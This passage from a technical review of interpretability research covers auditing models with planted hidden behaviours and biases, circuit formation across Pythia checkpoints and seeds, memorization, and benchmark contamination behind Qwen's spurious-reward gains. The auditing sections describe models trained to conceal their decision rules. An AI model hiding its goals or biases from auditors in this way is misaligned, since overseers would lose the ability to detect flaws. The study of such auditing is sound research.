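The limit can also be well above the real gain. If the auditor is already 75% sure of a "yes", and the tool raises this to 80% half the time and lowers it to 70% the other half, I is about 0.0067 and the limit is 5.8 points. But the real gain is zero, because the auditor predicts "yes" either way and is still right 75% of the time.

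If the model's explanation already reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help an auditor who makes perfect use of that explanation. Real auditors don't, so a tool can still help them by pointing out something they could have worked out themselves. The formula also assumes that the auditor can't ask the model about the new case. In Pando, relevance patching led by about 10 points when the auditing program saw only three decisions, but the lead shrank as the program saw more, so internal access was partly a substitute for asking more questions.

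### Weights or computation

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested the effect of letting an auditor ask unlimited questions. A debate in November 2026 concerned whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could understand a small neural network just by reading its weights. Some of the demonstrations had also let it run code, so it was unclear whether reading the weights or running code had mattered. Liu and Yang trained networks to predict deaths from a type of brain haemorrhage in simulated patients. They planted a relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk that rose sharply above a certain laboratory value, and asked Astra to find it.

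With the weights in its prompt and no tools, Astra found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but in only 4 of 6 runs on networks with 3,457. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did equally well whether the tool gave it the weights or only the network's predictions.

Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that missed some deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified this group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. Its one false alarm on an unbiased network came when it had the weights. A simple search program found nearly the same group in under a second, although Liu and Yang had designed the program knowing what kind of group to look for. Astra needed the weights to repair the biased network, which was the task it did worst.

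These networks are much easier to test than a language model because they have at most 20 inputs, so an auditor can vary each one and try many combinations. A language model accepts any text, and thousands of queries could miss a behaviour that appears only after one unusual phrase. Even the smallest Pythia model is about 1,800 times the size of the largest network in the study. The result is a good reason to give auditors computing power and unlimited queries when they examine small medical models, but it is weak evidence about whether auditors can examine a chatbot without its weights.

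### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers planted every hidden behaviour in these experiments. A flaw that emerges gradually from ordinary training may be harder to find, because no document in the training data describes it. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, which may make white-box tools look more effective than they would on natural flaws.

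Careless fine-tuning can also make internal methods look worse. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the Pando models that had learned to give no explanation. Their general chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original Gemma's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from Gemma's. Wang and colleagues trained new versions with the same rules, using pairs of better and worse answers, which did less damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had improved most, so its poor results in Pando may be partly due to how Zhong and colleagues trained the models.

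They found a similar pattern in models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), an earlier study which found that the results of interpretability methods depended strongly and unpredictably on how the models had been trained. Across 19 small OLMo models with harmless planted quirks, the logit lens tended to work better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

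Wang and colleagues then planted more realistic flaws in Llama 3.1 8B. Some models recommended lower doses for Asian patients, some chose more aggressive treatment for young patients, and some were too quick to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. An AI agent audited 163 of these models, first by questioning them and then by adding white-box tools. Honesty steering, a sparse autoencoder and the Jacobian lens all helped the agent find the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered the agent's average score on the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

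The agent did best without white-box tools on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, which fits Pando's finding that internal tools add little when a model's explanations are truthful. Making the models more realistic did not consistently make their flaws easier to detect from their internals. In the Jacobian lens, models with the racial bias showed more signs of it when they had better medical knowledge, while models with the gender bias showed fewer when they had better chat quality.

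## What checkpoints and repeated training runs add

Researchers know when and how a model acquired a flaw they planted, but not an ability that developed during ordinary training. With a series of checkpoints, they can find out when a mechanism appears, whether the behaviour it is supposed to explain appears at the same time, and whether other parts of the model later take over its function.

### How induction heads copy a pattern

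If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, attention heads called induction heads raise the score of B as the next word. For example, after a story introduces Marissa Okafor, they raise the score of "Okafor" when "Marissa" appears again. This can work even if the name was not in the model's training data.

In the usual account, two heads in different layers work together. The first attends from each word to the previous one, so it adds to the vector at "Okafor" the information that the previous word was "Marissa". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Marissa" uses that information to put most of its attention on "Okafor", and copies the name into the vector that the model uses to predict the next word.

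In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads with 2,000 sequences of random tokens, so a model could not succeed by remembering familiar phrases. Each sequence contained a pair AB and ended with a second A. Xu measured how much attention each head gave to B at the final A, compared with other positions. A head passed if the ratio was at least 50, which in a sequence of 256 tokens requires less than a fifth of the head's attention to be on B. The table tracks one head in layer 4 of Pythia 1B.

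| Training tokens so far | Attention to B, relative to other positions |
|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 3.9 |
| 6.3 billion | 171.8 |
| 21 billion | 150.7 |
| 80 billion | 147.9 |
| 300 billion | 181.6 |

A researcher with only the final weights would have only the last row of the table. The earlier rows show that the head began to copy somewhere between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens. Xu separately checked step 1,000, at 2.1 billion tokens, and found that at least one head in the model already had a ratio of 125, so the first induction heads had probably formed by then. Their formation can't be dated as precisely in OLMoE, another model in Xu's study, because it has no public checkpoint from before 20 billion tokens and already had induction heads by that point.

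*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) linked the formation of induction heads to a bump in the loss curve and a sudden improvement in models' use of patterns in the prompt. The timing supports the idea that induction heads cause the improvement. But much else changes early in training, so the timing is weaker evidence than the result of switching the heads off.

### Four circuits across Pythia's training

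In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed the circuits for four simple tasks, including a version of the Alice and Bob task, through Pythia's checkpoints.

| Task | Example | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | A number above 32 |
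| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |

At each checkpoint, they estimated how much every connection between the model's components mattered to the task. They then kept just enough of the most important connections to achieve at least 80% of the full model's performance on their own. They tested this by replacing the activations on all the other connections with activations from a prompt that had a different answer. They tested behaviour in models with up to 12B parameters but looked for circuits only in models up to 2.8B, because of the compute required.

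Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar amount of text. Beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster, and the 6.9B and 12B models learned the John and Mary task more slowly than the medium-sized ones. The relevant heads appeared at about the time the models learned the tasks that use them. For example, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, just before the models learned the greater-than task.

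The John and Mary circuit has three steps. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has appeared twice. Their output goes to a second group of heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", while other heads lower the score of "John". The name-mover heads formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training, while performance on the task was improving or just before.

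The heads that performed these functions did not always keep performing them. In Pythia 160M, one head in layer 4 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences (predicting "Friday" after "Thursday", for example), lost this function near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 was gaining it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

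Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the three steps themselves had changed. For each link in the circuit, they measured how much of the total effect came through the expected kind of head. The figure was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It didn't shift greatly at any checkpoint they tested after the circuit had formed. The same steps appeared in every model size from 160M to 2.8B, with small differences in the kinds of head involved. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits.

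Whether a circuit persists therefore depends on how a researcher describes it. The claim that the layer 4 head is a name mover would be true of Pythia 160M at 10 billion tokens but false at 100 billion, while a description of the three steps would be true at both points. But Tigges and colleagues tracked the steps for only one of the four tasks, and their measures were based on the circuit in the finished 160M model, so they could miss a second method that the model used alongside that circuit. They also chose tasks easy enough for small models, and they expect that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

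### Heads that join and leave a circuit

Xu found similar turnover among induction heads. Besides Pythia 1B, Xu studied OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. In each model, Xu compared the first group of heads to pass the copying test with the group that passed at the end of training:

overlap = heads in both groups / heads in either group

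The overlap between the two groups of heads was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. Two groups of four heads that shared two would have an overlap of 2/6, or 0.33. In OLMo, the overlap was low only because new heads joined. In Pythia and OLMoE, strong early heads also dropped out. The ratios of OLMoE's top two early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

A head that no longer passes the test may still be useful, so Xu also tested the effect of removing heads. When the circuit first formed in Pythia, removing the heads that would later drop out lowered accuracy on the copying test by 10.2 points. At the end of training, removing them made no measurable difference. By then they attended mostly to the first token of the text, whatever it was, a common pattern called an attention sink.

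In OLMoE, however, removing the head whose ratio had fallen from 156 to 1 still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. That was a large drop, because accuracy on these random sequences was only about 4% to 5% by the end. The head had switched to finding the previous occurrence of the current word, which Xu argues is an earlier step in the same copying process. A list of induction heads based only on attention patterns would have left it out. No other model in the study had a head that changed function in this way, so it is unclear how common this is.

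Widely spaced checkpoints can make a change look more sudden than it was. In OLMo, the share of heads with attention sinks rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints in Xu's sample. Those checkpoints were 147 billion tokens apart, about half the length of Pythia's full training run.

### The order in which a larger circuit forms

Induction heads match identical words, but learning a new task from examples often requires matching by meaning. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave models short sentences followed by made-up labels, such as "bar" after complaints and "foo" after praise, and then had them label a new sentence. In three fully trained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, Gao and Gao found heads that store the class of each example at its label. Other heads, which work like induction heads but match classes instead of words, find the labels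 that fit the new sentence.

To see how this circuit develops, Gao and Gao tested checkpoints of two OLMo 2 models.

| Ability | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a label that has appeared twice | By 21 billion tokens, the first checkpoint tested | By 42 billion tokens, the first checkpoint tested |
| Usually gives no label if none has repeated | Between 315 and 839 billion tokens | By 42 billion tokens |
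| Prefers the label of the matching class | Never | By 630 billion tokens |

Gao and Gao conclude that the parts of the circuit form in this order, which is plausible because a model can't select which label to copy before it can copy labels. But they didn't observe the whole sequence in either model. The 7B model already had the first two abilities at its first checkpoint, and the 1B model never acquired the third. They also inferred when the second and third abilities appeared from the models' answers, not from the heads themselves, and used only 30 prompts per checkpoint. They tried Pythia 1.4B as well, but it performed at chance at all six checkpoints they tested, so its detailed training record couldn't help establish the order.

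### Following features with crosscoders

An attention head keeps the same position in the model throughout training, so researchers can find it again at the next checkpoint. The features of a sparse autoencoder are harder to follow. If researchers train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, the 200th feature of one has no connection with the 200th feature of the next. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single set of features for several checkpoints.

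Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and BLOOM 1B. For a piece of text, the crosscoder computes:

f = ReLU(Σ M(c) x(c) + b)

x̂(c) = D(c) f + d(c)

Here x(c) is the model's activation at checkpoint c, the sum runs over the checkpoints, and f lists how active each feature is. All checkpoints share this list, but each has its own matrices M(c) and D(c) and constant d(c). The training penalties resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, so a feature's column of D(c) shrinks towards zero at any checkpoint where the feature does not help rebuild the activations.

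Bayazit and colleagues then estimated, at each checkpoint, how much removing each feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form. They expressed each effect as a share of the feature's total across the checkpoints, so effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 at three checkpoints would become shares of 50%, 25% and 25%.

Researchers compared Pythia 1B checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. A feature for the word fragment "-ans" had most of its effect early on (53%, 33% and 15% at the three checkpoints), while a feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last checkpoint. The model's accuracy on verb agreement had passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but the features behind it continued to change. Someone who tracked only accuracy would have concluded that the model had finished learning verb agreement. In BLOOM, which was trained on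 many languages, features for individual languages gradually gave way to shared ones.

The broader trend, from word fragments to grammatical categories, is less certain because it depends on people's descriptions of what each feature responds to, which Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge are partly subjective. They also warn that features from early checkpoints are harder to interpret and that the choice of checkpoints can affect the conclusions.

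### How the choice of checkpoints can create a pattern

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) encountered a clear case of the second problem in *Learning to Read Out*. They fitted crosscoders to the table U, which converts a model's last vector into a score for every token. This required only the weights at 32 checkpoints and no text. In Pythia 1B, 24% of the features seemed to peak early and then fade, but leaving out the checkpoints before step 256 reduced that share to 0.02%.

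The fading may still be real, because some features may have peaked and faded before step 256, but those steps make up less than 0.2% of training. A paper that reported only the first figure would suggest that a quarter of the features fade over training, when the result depends almost entirely on a few checkpoints close to the random starting weights. Their finding that the table changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600 was more robust, and held for 20 of the 21 crosscoders they fitted to Pythia models.

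The table's development also complicates any attempt to date an ability from a model's answers. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model's preference for "are" over "is" is:

h · (u(are) − u(is))

Here h is the last vector, and u(are) and u(is) are the two words' rows in U. Suppose h is (2, 1) and u(are) − u(is) is (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so "is" scores higher. If later training changes the difference to (1, 0), the same h gives 2 and "are" scores higher. The model's answer has improved even though h contains the same information as before.

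He and colleagues found this effect with the same sentence in Pythia 1B at step 1,000. The model preferred "is", but its vector favoured "are" when they used the final version of U. On a larger set of sentences, using the final U raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. This evidence is not very strong, because the gain disappeared when they first rotated the final U to line up with the earlier one. Probes provide better evidence. In Pythia 6.9B, a linear probe could identify almost perfectly by step 512 whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance.

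The first induction heads and some of the circuits that Tigges and colleagues studied form at around this stage of training. If a model's answers improve at this stage, the cause may be a new mechanism, or U may have become able to use information the model already had. The delay can depend on a training setting. When He and colleagues trained three small models that differed only in how fast U learned, faster learning closed the gap sooner but barely changed the final loss. They trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the timing varies by chance.

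### Why one training run is a sample of one

Most studies of checkpoints follow a single training run, so they can't show whether their findings would hold in another. If an attention head in layer 4 stops performing its function at 30 billion tokens, the researcher doesn't know whether another run with the same training setup would have a similar head, or whether that head would stop performing it at the same point in training. To find out, the researcher needs models trained with different random seeds, because more checkpoints from the same run don't show how much runs vary.

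Few developers release checkpoints or repeated training runs. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) considers the objection that this makes generalizability too difficult to study, and replies that the difficulty doesn't make the question less important. Trott adds that downloadable models are not a representative sample, because their makers mostly trained them for particular commercial or research purposes. Trott also accepts that not every study needs repeated runs or checkpoints.

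For Pythia, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, filled part of this gap. They trained the 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M models with nine new seeds each and saved the usual 154 checkpoints from every run:

5 sizes × 9 seeds × 154 checkpoints = 6,930 new checkpoints

Counting the original runs, researchers now have ten runs of each of these sizes. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the training text. It also changes the passages themselves, because the training program shuffles documents before packing them into passages. Van der Wal and colleagues released the text for each seed, so researchers can look up what a run was trained on. But if two runs differ, researchers can't tell whether the starting weights or the text caused the difference.

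Average results were very stable. In nearly all the runs, accuracy began to improve around step 1,000. Probe results for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, also began to improve then and mostly levelled off by about step 10,000. They changed over training in similar ways across model sizes too, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99.

On two sets of science questions, runs of the same size had similar overall scores but often gave different answers to individual questions. Cohen's kappa between their answers was only about 0.5 by the end of training. On a test with four equally common answers, that means two runs agree on about 62.5% of questions. A researcher could therefore trust a single run for an average score, but not for whether Pythia 160M runs generally get a particular question right.

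Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, were outliers. Their loss suddenly jumped during training, and they finished with unusually low accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues grouped all the checkpoints into stages based on statistics of the weights. Both outliers departed from the normal sequence of stages long before their accuracy fell. However, the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably, so it is not yet a practical early warning.

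Two unstable runs out of ten is a high rate for the largest size in the set. A team that trained only one 410M model might easily have got an unstable run and mistaken its problems for a general property of models that size. Mechanisms can also vary between these runs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that one of five 410M runs had not learned the John and Mary task by the end of training. The five included both unstable runs, so the failure may be connected with their instability. Researchers still use the ten 410M runs. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), for example, measures social bias at 40 checkpoints of each.

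### Testing a finding on other seeds

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used the new seeds to test their own result about how models work out the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the original Pythia 14M, they found two heads in layer 3 that attend from "lamb" to the word before it. The heads began to do this between about training steps 1,000 and 2,000, when the model's representations of such words also came closer to people's judgements of their meanings.

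Disabling the two heads harmed those representations more than disabling two other heads in the same layer did. Disabling one of the two did more harm early in training, and disabling the other did more harm later, a pattern Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton". A test on the final weights alone would have missed most of the first head's contribution.

They then repeated the search for such heads on the nine other seeds, using all 154 checkpoints of each. In every run, the model's representations improved sharply at about the same point, and the largest changes in attention again came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

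A paper based only on the original run could therefore have reported both when these heads form and where they are, with no way to tell that only the timing generalizes. Rivière and Trott did not repeat the disabling experiments on the other seeds, so they have not shown that the heads in those runs matter as much or hand off to one another in the same way. They also say that the runs trained on the same text in the same order, whereas van der Wal and colleagues changed the order with each seed. The difference between layers 3 and 4 may therefore come from the starting weights, the order of the training text, or both.

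## What known training data adds

Checkpoints can show when a model changed, but researchers also need the training text to find out why. The Pythia paper's case studies on gender bias, memorization and term frequency were the first to use the suite this way, and some of their conclusions have held up better than others.

### Retraining with different pronouns

Biderman and colleagues tested whether the pronouns in the training text affect a model's gender bias. They took checkpoints of the deduplicated 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models from 21 billion tokens before the end of training, then repeated the last 7% of training on the same text with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also repeated the last 21%, or 63 billion tokens.

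The original and retrained models started from the same weights and trained on the same passages in the same order, with only the pronouns changed. A difference in bias is therefore good evidence that the pronouns caused it. If the models had trained on different collections of text, the difference could have come from the topics, style or order of the passages. Someone with only Llama's weights could fine-tune it on feminine pronouns, but this would not show how Llama would have turned out if its original training text had been different.

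One of the two bias tests, WinoBias, uses sentences about people in different occupations. In one, a mover greets a librarian, and the model must choose "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". A score of 1 means the model always chooses the stereotypical pronoun, and 0.5 means it has no bias. The other test, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences.

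The WinoBias score fell at every model size, and the 6.9B model went from favouring stereotypes to going against them. The CrowS-Pairs scores also fell, most clearly for the larger models, which had been more biased to begin with. Accuracy on LAMBADA, the last-word test, barely changed. All of the retraining was during the second pass through the data, so the models had already been trained on these passages with the original pronouns.

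The experiment shows that changing pronouns late in training affects the scores, but lower scores may not mean weaker stereotypes. If half the WinoBias answers were "her", a model that chose "her" every time would score 0.5 and look unbiased. Such a preference can't explain why the 6.9B model went past 0.5, but it might explain some of the smaller changes. The CrowS-Pairs scores also fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the bias was changing or the test was unreliable.

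### Whether a passage's position affects memorization

Several of Pythia's developers expected models to memorize text better if it came late in training, because less training would follow it. If they were right, a developer could protect private text by putting it early in training.

Biderman and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if a model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They tested the start of every training passage and counted the memorized ones in each batch of 512. If position makes no difference, these counts should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate:

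P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

Here n is the number of memorized passages in a batch and λ is the average number per batch. Suppose λ is 2. The table compares a constant rate with one that is 1 in the first half of training and 3 in the second, which gives the same average.

| Memorized passages in a batch | Constant rate | Rate rises from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| 1 to 4 | 81.2% | 69.7% |
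| 5 or more | 5.3% | 9.4% |

In the 12B models, the number of memorized sequences closely matched a constant rate throughout training, with or without deduplication. Biderman and colleagues concluded that a text's position in the training order has little effect on whether it is memorized, so developers can't prevent memorization by putting the text at the beginning or end. They still advised putting sensitive text early, so that developers would have time to notice if the model memorized it.

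This method is better at ruling out large effects than small ones. If the rate in the example rose only from 1.8 to 2.2, the share of batches with no memorized passages would be 13.8%, almost the same as with a constant rate. Many memorized passages also appear repeatedly in the data, so they don't have a single position there.

Even with the same weights and data, researchers may not be able to exactly reproduce results that use the 32-token definition of memorization. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, sampled from an existing list of passages that Pythia models had memorized and could not confirm 10% to 20% of the sample. They suspect small numerical differences between computers, since one wrong token is enough to fail the test.

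A model may also complete a passage correctly because the passage is easy to predict. Eichin and colleagues studied memorized passages that occurred at most five times in the training data. By step 1,000, Pythia 1B already predicted them better than similar passages that it never memorized. But if the copies were spread evenly through training, fewer than 4% of these passages would have appeared by then. Most of the early advantage must therefore have come from something other than seeing the passages themselves, such as simpler wording or similar text elsewhere in the data.

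### Comparing passages before and after training on them

To separate memorization from ease of prediction, researchers need to know how well the model would have predicted a passage if it had never trained on it. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, estimated this for Pythia with difference-in-differences, a method from economics:

memorization = (change on passages used in training) − (change on unseen passages)

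One way to estimate memorization is to compare how much the average log-probability changes for passages the model trained on and for unseen passages. Both changes are measured from just before the model trained on the first group to a later checkpoint. Suppose the average for the first group rises from −100 to −90, while the average for unseen passages rises from −102 to −95. The first group improved by 10 and the second by 7, so the estimate of memorization is 3. The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model had not trained on the first. It estimates average memorization for groups of passages, not for individual passages.

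Lesci and colleagues applied this to the deduplicated models' first pass through the data, using 14,300 sampled training passages and 2,000 unseen ones. They found that position did matter. Passages had the largest immediate effect early in training, when the learning rate was high, but the models had forgotten many of those early passages by the end of the first pass. The models remembered the most recent passages best. Lesci and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Pythia paper's because the two studies used different measures and statistics. Their measure can detect a small increase in a passage's probability, whereas the 32-token test detects only perfect recall.

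Researchers could not use this method on Llama or Qwen, even with checkpoints, because they would not know when each passage appeared in training or which passages the models had never seen.

### Planting text at random

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test by planting text in the training data of their own models. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. One version of each was trained only on the web text, and the other was also trained on planted book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions. They randomly assigned each planted item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed matching documents from the web text to keep these counts accurate. The planted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set.

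Researchers randomly assigned how many times each item appeared in the training data, so they could separate the effect of repetition from that of simple wording. The models memorized an item better when it appeared more often, and less well when the same number of copies was spread through a larger training set.

For six more 1-billion-parameter models, Wei and colleagues planted the text only during certain parts of training. When it appeared only in the first quarter, the final model did not memorize it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the copies were spread throughout. This supports Lesci and colleagues' finding that models remember recent text better. Wei and colleagues also recommend putting sensitive text early in training, but their reason is that the model will probably forget it, not that developers will have time to notice a problem.

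The Pythia paper's negative answer is therefore too broad. It may still hold for passages repeated throughout training, since moving one copy leaves the others in place. Eichin and colleagues found some evidence for this distinction. In Pythia 1B, training on other text tended to undo memorization of frequently repeated passages, which may be why those passages need repeating. It had little effect on the rare passages the model had memorized.

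### How often a term appears

In the third case study, Biderman and colleagues tested whether models did better on questions about terms that appeared more often in their training text. They gave the deduplicated models arithmetic problems such as "What is 24 times 7?" and counted how often the first number had appeared in the text up to each checkpoint. They did the same for trivia questions, using the people, places and other things that each question and answer mentioned.

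They reported that accuracy began to correlate with frequency after step 65,000, 45% of the way through training, in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The correlation was largely absent from smaller models, which rarely answered correctly however common the terms were. The table shows how much more accurate the models were, in percentage points, on multiplication problems with the most common tenth of numbers than on those with the least common tenth. Each prompt included four worked examples.

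| Training step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The large and small models clearly differ, but it is not clear that the effect starts suddenly at step 65,000. Both larger models already had gaps of about 30 points at step 39,000, and the gaps mostly kept widening. The size of the gap also depended on the prompt. Without worked examples, the 2.8B model's gap stayed below 11 points.

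The correlation also does not show that frequency caused the higher accuracy. Numbers such as 1 and 10 are common, but they are also easy to multiply by, and Biderman and colleagues did not change how often any number appeared, as they had done with pronouns. Hubble provides better evidence that frequency improves recall of facts, because Wei and colleagues chose at random how often each fact appeared, and their models recalled the frequent ones better. This does not show that repeating a number makes a model better at multiplying it.

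### Whether common and rare words use different circuits

A model might also handle common and rare words with different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this by sorting Pythia's vocabulary into four bands by how often each token appears in the Pile. Their main task was a copying task in which the model sees "A B C D", some other tokens and then "A B C", and should predict "D". They kept the task the same and varied which band the tokens came from.

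They looked for circuits with ACDC, an automated method that repeatedly removes the connections that affect the output least. They ran it three times for each band and three times for a mixed sample of tokens in each of five models, from 70M to 1.4B parameters, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. A researcher could easily have concluded that the models copied rare tokens in a special way.

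But connections that ACDC had found for only one band generally helped with the others. In every model above 70M, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal states between bands and found them interchangeable. Rerunning ACDC on the same band also produced different circuits, so most of the apparent specialization probably came from the search method.

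To make sure their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished the two. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in Pythia gave the same result as the copying task. They did not check for specialized features within a component, so there could still be a finer difference.

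Many earlier studies would have missed the problem because, when they evaluated a circuit, they kept every outgoing connection from a selected component, including those outside the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Their results are also a reason for caution when circuits seem to change between checkpoints or random seeds, since a different list of connections may describe the same mechanism.

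### Matching outputs to training text

A researcher can start with a model's answer and look for its source, rather than start with the training text and measure its effect. Tools such as Ai2's OlmoTrace search the training data for text that matches the output. Ai2 advertises "full traceability back to training data" for Olmo 3, and says people can trace the model's reasoning to the data and training decisions behind it.

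Matching text shows that a model could have learned the words from a particular document, but the model might have produced them anyway, and a common phrase may match thousands of documents. An answer learned from a paraphrase may not match any document. In one Hubble experiment, Wei and colleagues trained models on reworded biographies, and the models could still supply personal details in response to new prompts. Searching for matching text is therefore a good way to find copying, but failing to find a match doesn't rule out that an answer came from the training data.

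### Random rewards and contaminated tests

Outsiders can't search the training data of Alibaba's Qwen models, which became a problem in 2025 when the models produced a strange result. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a program normally checks each answer and rewards it if it is correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the check with a coin toss, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The gain was 29.1 points with correct rewards and 24.1 points when only selected wrong answers earned a reward.

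The same tricks usually failed on Llama and OLMo 2. This was a problem because many researchers had tested new training methods mainly or only on Qwen. Shao and colleagues tried two of these methods on other models and, with few exceptions, saw no improvement.

Shao and colleagues proposed that training brought out a habit Qwen already had. Qwen2.5-Math often worked through problems by writing computer code, although it could not run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it did not. Training with false rewards increased the share of answers containing code from 65% to over 90%. In a later version of the paper, they attributed the effect of random rewards to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how far each update can change the model. They argued that clipping favours responses the model was already likely to give.

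In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected instead that Qwen had seen the test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

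Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with Llama's 2.4%. It produced no exact completions on the two newest tests. This is strong evidence that the older problems, or close copies, were in Qwen's training data, although Wu and colleagues had to infer this from the model's outputs.

In Hubble, Wei and colleagues planted benchmark questions in the training data, and a single copy of a question was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The models generally did no better on new questions from the same benchmarks. On WinoGrande, which tests what a word in a sentence refers to, they did worse on planted questions in an unfamiliar format than on questions they had never seen. A high score on a contaminated test can therefore be a poor measure of a model's general ability.

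The presence of contamination doesn't prove that it caused Qwen's gains from random rewards, so Wu and colleagues tested this with new arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable. They concluded that false rewards had helped Qwen recall answers. They also found that, before training with rewards, Qwen did much better on MATH-500 without the usual chat formatting, so part of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format.

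Chen and colleagues (2026) disagreed in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, arguing that random rewards can also help models on uncontaminated problems. In their account, a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce, so it suffers less harm. They believed their own training problems were uncontaminated because the datasets were not among the sources Qwen's developers had listed, but outsiders could not check whether that list was complete.

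Other researchers proposed mechanisms but had the same gap in their evidence. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that false rewards make Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the question open because the main studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

Experiments on fully open models had already shown that Qwen's result was not general. Shao and colleagues hoped that OLMo's public data would also help explain where such differences came from. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and newly generated arithmetic problems. After 34 billion tokens of training, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from a starting score of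 2.5%, but random rewards added only 4.3. Only 5 billion tokens into mid-training, the next stage, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

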